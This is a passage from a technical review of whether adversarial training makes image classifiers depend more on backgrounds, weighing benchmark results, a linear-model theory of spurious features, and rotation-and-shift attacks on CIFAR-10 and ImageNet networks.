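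The rotation test used a different network but the same 3D models, so a quirk in how adversarially trained networks respond to these renderings could have produced both the original observation and its apparent confirmation. The test also covered only yaw. Zooming had surprised participants too, but Sietzen and colleagues compared each view only with a prototype at the same distance, so their scores don't measure the effect of zoom. They also did not test image-plane rotation (tilting the picture itself).

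*Noise or Signal*, which the paper cites, had already reported that adversarial training did not help reduce dependence on backgrounds, so the paper's claim that nobody had yet discussed these weaknesses is too strong in that case.

No later paper appears to have repeated the comparison on the Backgrounds Challenge with other adversarially trained networks. Newer benchmarks, including *ImageNet-E* (2023) and *ObjectCompose* (2024), also alter backgrounds, but they use their own images and editing methods. The closest independent support comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022), which corrupts either the object or its background in place and compares the resulting losses of accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNets were significantly less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than ResNets with standard training. Because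 the original background remains, new scenery and badly cut edges can't explain that result.

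## Do adversarially trained classifiers depend more on backgrounds?

Classifiers trained against ℓ2 perturbations usually depend more on backgrounds, but the evidence is mixed for those trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 study of 20 adversarially trained networks. The networks' lower clean accuracy could explain much of this greater dependence, though probably not all of it.

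### The background gap

A score on the Backgrounds Challenge combines the effect of misleading backgrounds with the damage done by cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues also published image sets that make it possible to separate the two effects.

These sets belong to ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each of its nine classes. An algorithm called GrabCut traces the outline of each object, and Xiao and colleagues removed very bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. In the MIXED-SAME set, a dog gets the background of another dog photograph. In the MIXED-RAND set, it gets a background from a randomly chosen class, perhaps fish or vehicle. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

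background gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND

Both sets contain rough edges and traces of the original backgrounds, so the effects of these flaws should largely cancel out. The accuracy gap between the sets is 6.0 percentage points for Xiao and colleagues' standard ResNet-50. The random background sometimes comes from the object's own class, so the gap slightly understates the harm from backgrounds that always come from a different class.

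Standard networks rely considerably on backgrounds. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on images without the object still classified about 40–50% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs classified about 35% of them correctly as a whole but failed when the same object was placed on a random background. The background misled it on only about 3% of the original photographs. Using the background therefore helps with photographs like those in the training set but hurts when objects appear in unusual places.

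### Training on random backgrounds

A direct way to reduce this dependence is to train on MIXED-RAND, where the background says nothing about the label. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on the others. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Training images | Original photographs | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | Background gap |
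|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 20.2 |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 23.0 |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | −0.2 |

Training on MIXED-RAND eliminated the gap, but accuracy on the original photographs fell by 12.7 points. The network trained on MIXED-SAME (middle row) could still learn from the background, yet it lost 10.9 points on the same photographs. Both networks trained only on cut-and-pasted images, which probably explains most of the loss. Removing the information in the background seems to have lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

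Other changes to training helped much less. Using 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and using more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Adversarial training didn't help either in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but that doesn't establish Sietzen and colleagues' hypothesis that it makes the dependence on backgrounds worse.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

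Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested this stronger claim in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They used published ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, there was one standard network and ten adversarially trained ones, one for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), which gave 20 adversarially trained networks in total. The adversarial training used three PGD steps per image.

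On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had larger background gaps than the standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Moayeri and colleagues also calculated each gap as a percentage of the network's accuracy on MIXED-SAME. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

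The counts need some caution because sampling error in each gap is probably close to one percentage point, so a network's gap could be larger or smaller than the standard network's by chance. The ten ℓ2 networks also share two baselines. If the standard ResNet-18 happened to have an unusually small gap, all five adversarially trained ResNet-18s would look worse. The almost steady growth of the gaps with the training budget is more convincing, since chance would be unlikely to produce it. For ℓ∞ networks, five out of ten is what chance would give on average.

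The second test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. The classifier labels each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new last layer on the training images, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network of the same architecture.

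Waterbirds measures something slightly different from ImageNet-9. The new last layer can use any features the frozen network provides, and training rewards it for using the background. A large difference could therefore mean that the network represents backgrounds especially well, or that it poorly represents the details that distinguish bird species, leaving the last layer with little else to use.

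### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri and colleagues also ran tests that need no cutting and pasting. These tests compare a network's sensitivity to core features with its sensitivity to spurious features. Core features are the parts of an image that belong to the object and determine its label. A spurious feature, such as a background, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

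The method comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, which compared the effects of noise on the object and on the background. If noise on the object lowers accuracy by 40 points and noise on the background lowers it by 10, the network evidently depends mostly on the object. If the losses are 30 and 20 points, the background matters more than in the first case. The score is the difference between the losses, adjusted so that networks with different overall resistance to noise can be compared. A lower score means that the background matters more relative to the object. On average, the models in that study were more sensitive to noise on the object, although some accurate models were much more sensitive to background noise on particular images.

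The regions came from two datasets. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes made from 20 ImageNet classes, with an outline of each object. Each network needs a new last layer to classify images into these ten classes. Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the networks can run unchanged, and it marks the core regions with soft-edged masks.

| Test | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
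| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger loss on mismatched Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Lower relative sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 | Yes, falling as the budget rises | Yes |
| Lower relative sensitivity to core regions on Salient ImageNet-1M | Yes, falling as the budget rises | No |

The ℓ2 results agree across all four tests, even though the tests used different images and methods, so bad cut-outs or the retrained last layers are unlikely to have caused the whole effect. For ℓ∞ networks, background dependence increases most clearly on RIVAL10 and does not increase in the test on the networks' original 1,000-class task.

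Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain this. With only ten classes, backgrounds differ greatly between classes, so an attacker has to change a background a lot to make it resemble that of another class. With 1,000 classes, a much smaller change may be enough, so the background offers less protection. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it separately.

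### Photographs taken in people's homes

ObjectNet provides evidence from real photographs, which workers took of household objects in their own homes, often at unusual angles. Of its object classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on these photographs with accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. These corruptions affect the object and its background equally and leave the object in a matching scene, whereas objects in ObjectNet often appear without their usual backgrounds.

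Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly the same for all networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for the adversarially trained ones. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces robustness to changes that break the link between object and background, even after allowing for lower accuracy on ordinary images.

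This comparison is less specific to backgrounds than the conclusion implies. ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint, and adversarially trained networks may be unusually sensitive to those changes. The result is consistent with both of Sietzen and colleagues' hypotheses, so it can't distinguish between them.

Dividing by ImageNet accuracy is also an imperfect correction, because it assumes that a weaker standard network would keep the same fraction of its accuracy. Suppose a standard network scores 75% on ImageNet and 30% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.40. If a weaker standard network scored 60% on ImageNet and lost the same 45 points, it would score 15% on ObjectNet, and lower accuracy alone would have reduced the ratio to 0.25. The steady ratio on ImageNet-C makes the assumption more plausible, but doesn't show that it holds for ObjectNet.

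### How much could lower accuracy explain?

A network can become easier to mislead without giving backgrounds any more weight. For example, a dog's features might add 3 to the logit for "dog" while an underwater background adds 2 to the logit for "fish", so the network correctly predicts "dog". If a different training method made the network worse at recognising dogs, so that their features added only 1.5, it would predict "fish" with the same background. The background gap would rise even though the network's response to the background hadn't changed.

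Adversarial training could easily have this effect because it lowers clean accuracy considerably. In Moayeri and colleagues' experiments, the standard ResNet-18 had 69.79% accuracy on ImageNet, while the one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had 45.59%.

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds, even among models without adversarial training. The more accurate networks still used the background, since they classified images without objects somewhat better, but it was less likely to override the object. The table below compares some of Xiao and colleagues' standard networks with Moayeri and colleagues' two ResNet-50s.

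| Network | Source | ImageNet accuracy | Share of MIXED-SAME accuracy lost on MIXED-RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MobileNet, standard | Xiao and colleagues | 67.9% | 19.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, standard | Xiao and colleagues | 77.2% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | Xiao and colleagues | 77.6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard | Moayeri and colleagues | 75.80% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget of 5 | Moayeri and colleagues | 56.13% | 18.9% |

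The small MobileNet lost 13.6 of its 69.7 points, a slightly larger share than the most heavily trained ℓ2 ResNet-50 lost, even though the MobileNet's ImageNet accuracy was almost 12 points higher. A network can evidently depend this much on backgrounds without adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues' figures come from the first version of *Noise or Signal*, published in June 2020. The final version, from 2021, keeps the conclusion about more accurate models but gives the share of objects vulnerable to adversarial backgrounds as 88% instead of 87.5%, so other figures may also differ slightly.

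A rough calculation shows how large the effect of accuracy could be. If the standard ResNet-50 scored 82% on MIXED-SAME, a relative loss of 9.7% would take it to 74%, multiplying its odds of being right by about 0.63. If the adversarially trained network scored 70% on MIXED-SAME and random backgrounds reduced its odds by the same factor, its accuracy would fall to about 59%, a relative loss of 15%. On these assumptions, the lower starting point would account for more than half of the rise from 9.7% to 18.9%. Using relative gaps therefore doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, and may even exaggerate the difference between a strong network and a weak one.

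Still, accuracy is a poor predictor of the gap, as EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 show. The gap also depends heavily on the training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on ImageNet images from the nine broad classes, it classified 96.3% of the original test photographs correctly, compared with 96.2% for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. But its background gap was 14.3 points instead of 6.0. They could not explain the difference.

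The best evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation comes from comparing the two kinds of adversarial training. Salman and colleagues' ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks form pairs with similar clean accuracy, such as 56.13% (ℓ2) and 54.53% (ℓ∞) for the ResNet-50s with the largest budgets. Moayeri and colleagues use this similarity to justify comparing the two kinds of network, but it also controls for accuracy. The ℓ∞ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs. If low accuracy were the only cause, the ℓ∞ networks should have had larger background gaps than the standard ones at least as often as the ℓ2 networks did, but they had them only about half as often. So ℓ2 training probably increases dependence on backgrounds more than its loss of accuracy alone would, unless ℓ∞ training reduces that dependence and so hides the effect of its own low accuracy.

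The networks trained with small budgets give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Four of the ten ℓ2 networks had budgets of 0.25 or 0.5, and their clean accuracy was only 1.7 to 4.3 points below that of the standard networks. Only one ℓ2 network failed to show a larger gap, so at least three of these four showed one. However, their increases in the gap are probably small and could be within sampling error.

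As with the Backgrounds Challenge, there is no direct comparison between an adversarially trained network and a standard one of equal accuracy. In Moayeri and colleagues' collection, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.43% accuracy) could be compared with the standard ResNet-18 (69.79%), but any difference could still come from their architectures. For the ℓ∞ networks, the effect may disappear once accuracy is equal.

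### More architectures

Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on ten adversarially trained versions of Wide ResNet-50, which has more filters per layer than ResNet-50. They also tested ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt, each adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The results broadly matched those for the ordinary ResNets. The Wide ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the standard version's, even when measured in percentage points instead of relative to accuracy, so the increase is hard to attribute to relative gaps making less accurate networks look worse.

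In some cases, however, ℓ∞ training reduced the gap. Moayeri and colleagues think lower accuracy may have contributed, because a less accurate network has fewer correct answers to lose. Their theory of why adversarial training affects background dependence explains how an ℓ∞ network could ignore the background, but not how it could depend on the background less than a standard network does.

### Recent evidence on backgrounds

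In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which such a reduction can occur. They trained simple linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. One feature always indicated the class, apart from random noise, and the other agreed with it in most training examples but only half of the test examples. When that link was moderately strong, ℓ∞ perturbations made the classifiers more accurate on the test examples over a wide range of settings. When the link was very strong, the perturbations helped only if the reliable feature was also the easier one to learn. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently help.

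This fits the mixed results for ℓ∞ networks, since backgrounds in ImageNet vary in how strongly they correlate with a class and how easy they are to recognise. But Wang and colleagues used no photographs, and note that it is hard to measure how easily a network can separate a real feature such as a background. Their result shows that ℓ∞ training can in principle reduce dependence on a spurious feature, but not that it did so in any of Moayeri and colleagues' networks.

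In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) provided a more detailed way to measure background dependence. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 260 backgrounds and ranked each combination by how much the object's class differed from the class that originally appeared there. They estimated this difference from the final layers of ten trained classifiers. Across 953,862 composite images, all 35 models tested became less accurate as the difference grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar combinations than for the most similar ones. The decline remained after they accounted for the object's size and position, how hard each background and cut-out was in general, and visible edges.

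None of the 35 models had adversarial training, so this experiment doesn't directly test Sietzen and colleagues' hypothesis. It shows that many newer standard networks still depend on backgrounds, and it provides a finer measure of that dependence than a single gap. If accuracy fell more steeply with background dissimilarity in adversarially trained networks, that would be good evidence that they depend more on background content. If they lost about the same amount of accuracy on every new background, general sensitivity to pasted images would be a better explanation. Bersch and colleagues also found that accuracy sometimes rose with dissimilarity, more often for human-related scenes than for natural ones, so results from a handful of backgrounds may be misleading.

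*ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) places ImageNet objects in real scenes and on textures, random noise, plain white and plain black. The plain backgrounds resemble the uniform green that lowered the race car's probability in Perturber. They contain little that could suggest another class, so a large loss of accuracy on them would point to unfamiliar surroundings as the cause rather than misleading ones.

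Training method may also matter less than training data. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a study that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and concluded that training data influenced reliance on such cues more than training method did. Xiao and colleagues' results for two ResNet-50s are consistent with this. Neither model was adversarially trained, but the one trained on a narrower set of classes had more than double the background gap of the other.

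### When a matching background helps against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse relationship, whether a spurious feature makes a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They then gave ResNet-18s standard training and attacked them on test images with the same pattern of tints.

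The networks' accuracy rose, both on clean images and under attack, as the tint became a more reliable sign of the class group. The gain was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A similar experiment with brighter and darker images gave the same result. As Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, this is an artificial example. The tint is also unusually hard to remove, since an attacker with a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, could undo only about an eighth of it.

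They found the same pattern with real backgrounds. They trained networks further on either MIXED-SAME or MIXED-RAND and attacked them on test images of the same kind. The MIXED-SAME networks, which could use matching backgrounds, were more accurate than the MIXED-RAND networks, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack than on clean images. A background can therefore help a network withstand small perturbations, as long as the background still matches the object at test time.

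Adversarial perturbations can also teach a network to use backgrounds. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks trained on images that were adversarially perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled as that class. On Waterbirds, these networks focused heavily on the background, and in the worst case they misclassified every waterbird shown on land. Perturbations designed to make plausible changes to the image greatly reduced the problem, and the resulting networks did better on Waterbirds than networks with standard training. Adversarial training keeps the correct labels, so these results don't show its effects, but they suggest that ordinary adversarial perturbations can carry a good deal of information about backgrounds.

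## Why would training against small pixel changes increase reliance on backgrounds?

A likely reason is that a network that also relies on the background gives an attacker more to overwrite. If it recognises a dog by both the dog and the lawn, the attacker has to split a fixed ℓ2 budget between them instead of using it all on the dog. Moayeri and colleagues found that, in a simple linear model, ℓ2 training increases the use of spurious features, but ℓ∞ training does so only if those features take larger changes to overwrite than the core features do.

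### The linear model

The model predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in a list x by a weight and adding up the results. The true y depends only on the core features and random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features, so they carry information about y, but none that the core features don't already provide. The features and the noise follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.

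With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature. Adversarial training also has to allow for an attacker who can change x by any amount within a budget ε. Theorem 1 gives the resulting loss for any list of weights θ, using squared error:

adversarial loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

- σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. It is lowest at the true weights.
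- ‖θ‖q is the size of the weights in the "dual" norm, which measures how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction.
- c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. Both constants come from the Gaussian distribution.

The dual norm depends on the kind of budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by ε in the more harmful direction, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the ℓ1 norm of θ). An ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between features and does the most damage by dividing it in proportion to the weights, which gives ε times the ℓ2 norm of θ.

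The derivation is short. Let r be the error on one example before the attack. The attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖q in either direction and chooses the direction that increases the error, so the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖θ‖q)² = r² + 2ε‖θ‖q|r| + ε²‖θ‖q²

The average of r² over all examples is σ², and the average of |r| is c₁σ if the error is Gaussian. Splitting σ² into c₁²σ² and c₂σ², then collecting every term except c₂σ² into a square, gives the theorem. The proof follows the structure of an ℓ2 result in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) and extends it to other norms.

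Adversarial training therefore rewards small weights as well as accurate predictions. In this model, a spurious feature can't improve accuracy, but shifting some weight to it from a core feature can make ‖θ‖q smaller.

### An example with two features

This example is not from the paper. Let x₁ be the core feature, and let y be x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature x₂ is x₁ plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. The table gives the loss from Theorem 1 for three choices of weights.

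| Attack | Core only (1, 0) | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | Spurious only (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.383 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, x₂ three times as large | 0.340 | 0.183 | 0.085 |

Without an attack, the core feature alone does best, because x₂ only adds noise.

Under the ℓ2 attack, the weights (1, 0) have a length of 1, so the attacker can add 0.5 to the error. The loss is 0.36 × 0.01 + (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.5)², or about 0.340. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have a length of 0.71, so the attacker can add only 0.35. This reduction is much larger than the increase in error from the extra noise.

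Even a tiny ℓ2 budget makes it worth giving x₂ some weight, because moving 1% of the weight from x₁ to x₂ shortens θ by almost 1% but raises the ordinary squared error by only 0.01%. If the two weights must sum to 1, the best share for x₂ is about 8% at a budget of 0.01 and nearly half at 0.5.

The ℓ∞ attack is different because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 whether the model uses one feature or both. The attacker can add 0.5 to the error either way, so using x₂ adds noise without protecting against the attack, and no mixture can do better than the core feature alone.

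This changes when x₂ is three times as large, as in the last row. The model then needs only a third of the weight on x₂ to get the same effect, while the attacker can still change x₂ by only 0.5. When half of the prediction comes from x₂, the absolute weights add up to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.183. Dropping the core feature entirely lowers the loss further. At this scale, ℓ∞ training would make the model rely on x₂ even more than ℓ2 training did at equal scale.

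The equal-weights model does much worse when the two features are no longer correlated. Suppose x₁ has a variance of 1, and in a new setting x₂ varies as much as before but is unrelated to x₁. Without any attack, the squared error of the equal-weights model rises from 0.0125 to about 0.51, while that of the core-only model stays at 0.01.

### Simulations with five features

The loss in Theorem 1 is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best weights without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Moayeri and colleagues found these weights for two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features as their share of the total squared weight.

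Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share grew with the budget. For ℓ1, a large budget favours equal weights, so the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, such as 60% when three out of five are. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not rely on the spurious features when they were on the same scale as the core ones. When their scale was larger, its reliance on them grew with both the scale and the budget.

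For ℓ2, adding more spurious features also increased their share. This may matter for photographs, where the background often covers more pixels than the object. If a model spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over n pixels, the Euclidean length of the weights is only 1/√n, but their absolute values still sum to 1. Spreading weight over a large background can therefore protect a model well against an ℓ2 attacker without protecting it at all against an ℓ∞ attacker.

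Moayeri and colleagues also compared models that could use all five features with models restricted to the core ones, then randomly changed how the spurious features related to the rest of the data. The models with all five features were consistently more vulnerable to this change, including under ℓ∞ training with the spurious features scaled up threefold.

The paper describes the increased reliance on spurious features as proven, which slightly overstates the result. Theorem 1 gives the loss and implies that the best weights can include spurious features. The evidence for how reliance changes with the budget, norm and scale comes from simulations with a few sets of correlations.

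### How well does this explain the trained networks?

The theory fits the ℓ2 networks' larger background gaps, which mostly grew with the budget. It also fits the mixed results for ℓ∞ networks, but these are weaker evidence because the theory allows either outcome. A background's "scale" is roughly how much its pixels have to change before it suggests another class. The conjecture about the number of classes is based on the same idea. Moayeri and colleagues didn't measure the scale of any background, so one can explain a background gap of any size by assuming a correspondingly large or small scale.

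A better test would be to train one classifier only on backgrounds and another only on objects, then measure the ℓ∞ budget needed to fool each. The theory predicts that ℓ∞ training increases background dependence in datasets where the background classifier is harder to fool.

In the linear model, ordinary training already gives spurious features zero weight, so the theory can't explain why some ℓ∞ networks depend on backgrounds less than standard networks do. In a real photograph, an object may be small, blurred or partly hidden, and the background then adds information the network can't get from the object.

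In the more recent model from Wang and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature improves predictions on the training data and ordinary training gives it some weight. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations can then reduce reliance on the spurious feature, as it did when the spurious correlation was moderate.

Their results partly agree with the earlier theory. When the spurious feature was strongly linked to the label and easier to separate into classes than the core feature, training against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations could increase reliance on it. In their calculations, a feature is easier to separate when its class averages are further apart, so an attacker needs a larger change to make one class look like the other. This closely resembles the scale condition in the five-feature simulations.

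To keep the mathematics manageable, Wang and colleagues calculated the perturbations only once, from a classifier trained on clean data, and then trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They checked this shortcut by running full adversarial training on artificial data, and the results matched.

### Limits of the theory

Moayeri and colleagues name two main limitations. First, their core and spurious features are completely separate inputs. This is nearly true of backgrounds, which occupy their own pixels, but an object's colour can be a spurious feature of the same pixels that show its shape. Second, Theorem 1 describes the average loss over the whole distribution, as if training data were unlimited.

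Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analysed training on a finite dataset. The worst squared error on each training example has the same form as in the derivation above, with no need for Gaussian data. They also connected the two kinds of adversarial training to two standard statistical methods:

- ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression tends to share weight among correlated features.
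- ℓ∞ training resembles the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The Lasso tends to give weight to a few features and set the rest to zero.

On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, ℓ∞ training produced almost the same weights as the Lasso. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) also treats ℓ∞ training as a form of ℓ1 penalty. This supports the explanation for the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, since sharing weight among correlated features would make a network rely on the background.

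Ribeiro and colleagues proved that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small enough budget finds the smallest weights, in the dual norm, that fit the training data exactly. For ℓ2, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution, so a small ℓ2 budget would not change how much the model relies on backgrounds. Image classifiers usually have more weights than training images, so small budgets may matter less for them than the two-feature example suggests. But large adversarially trained networks often don't fit their training data exactly, and then the result doesn't apply.

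*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers rather than models that predict numbers, again with limited data. It shows how the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on how useful and how robust each direction in the data is, and which directions involve the largest trade-off. The model doesn't distinguish core from spurious features, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim about backgrounds.

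The largest gap is between linear models and deep networks. A linear model's features are fixed in advance, but a deep network learns its features from pixels, so training changes how far a pixel perturbation can move those features. The linear theory offers a plausible mechanism but can't predict how large the effect should be in a ResNet-50.

### Do spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability in the first place?

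Some researchers argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on spurious features. This seems to imply that adversarial training should reduce that reliance, not increase it.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, make this argument with a causal diagram. They divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which covers everything else. They assume that content and style are independent, but both affect the image, so once the image is known, learning about one gives information about the other. For example, a dark patch may be a dog or a shadow, and evidence of strong sunlight makes a shadow more likely. A network can therefore fit its training labels partly through style. A small perturbation can't change the style drastically, but it can alter the statistical link between style and label. Zhang and colleagues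 conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates in excessive reliance on such links.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) postulates that features such as background, colour and camera angle may make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Moayeri and colleagues object that their adversarially trained networks became less vulnerable to attack while relying more on backgrounds. Their experiment with tinted CIFAR-10 images is a more direct counterexample. In one version, they made 95% of the dog images greener and 5% redder. Networks with standard training withstood attacks better when the tint was a more reliable sign of the class group.

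The choice of groups probably made that effect larger. It gave opposite tints to cats and dogs, cars and trucks, deer and horses, and aeroplanes and ships. These pairs are among the most similar in CIFAR-10, so they are probably among the easiest for an attacker to swap. A tint that distinguished less similar classes might have helped less. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every spurious feature makes a network more vulnerable.

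It doesn't refute the weaker claim that some do, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their spurious features may differ from the ones in the earlier arguments. They clearly differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' argument, which uses a diagram that makes style independent of content. Backgrounds in ImageNet depend on the objects, since dogs appear on lawns more often than fish do.

Much of the disagreement disappears if whether a feature is spurious is kept separate from whether a small perturbation can overwrite it. These examples are only illustrative:

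| | Hard to overwrite | Easy to overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of a dog | The fine pattern of its fur |
| Spurious | The lawn behind it | A faint trace of image compression |

Adversarial training pushes a network to rely on features that small pixel changes can't easily overwrite, such as a lawn in the background. It can therefore make the network rely less on compression traces and more on lawns.

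Other theoretical work supports this preference. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses artificial data with robust features, which are sparse but resist perturbation, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. It proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests that this is partly because every feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss. Neither result implies that a network would drop a feature merely because it is spurious.

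Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed images towards another class, gave them that class's label, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified ordinary test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class in real photographs.

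But a pattern that is easy to overwrite isn't necessarily spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation could therefore disrupt a faint but real sign of a dog. This challenges *CausalAdv*'s assumption that perturbations must act on irrelevant factors because people don't notice the changes. The training method *CausalAdv* bases on its theory did improve robustness, but the paper notes that the method closely resembles existing adversarial training, so its success is weak evidence for the theory.

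It also isn't settled how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of adversarial examples, "adversarial bugs", which don't directly use non-robust features and appear to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Neither spurious nor non-robust features would be the cause of those examples.

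## Does adversarial training weaken robustness to rotating and shifting the image?

Adversarial training against pixel noise gives little or no protection against rotating and shifting an image. It is less clear whether this training makes networks more sensitive to these changes, because the strongest attacks also defeat most standard networks. Rotating and shifting move the whole picture within its own plane, so unlike yaw, they never reveal a new side of the object. Sietzen and colleagues' follow-up tests did not cover these changes.

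### Finding the worst rotation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction. The maximum shift is 24 pixels for ImageNet, 3 pixels for CIFAR-10, and 3 pixels for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Black pixels fill the space left at the edges.

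The attacker has only three numbers to choose: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- Grid search tries 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations, and succeeds if any of them causes a mistake.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations and keeps the most damaging one.
- The gradient attack starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps that increase the loss, as PGD does with pixel values.

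The table shows the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62 | 80.21 | 75.96 |
| Gradient | 62.69 | 33.24 | 63.12 |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.13 | 19.38 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 2.80 | 6.02 | 31.42 |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift lowered accuracy more than an attack using 200 gradient steps. As the angle and shift vary, the loss has many low peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck, unlike with pixel noise. The angles that fool a network are often scattered, so it may misclassify an image at 10° and 20° but classify it correctly at 15°.

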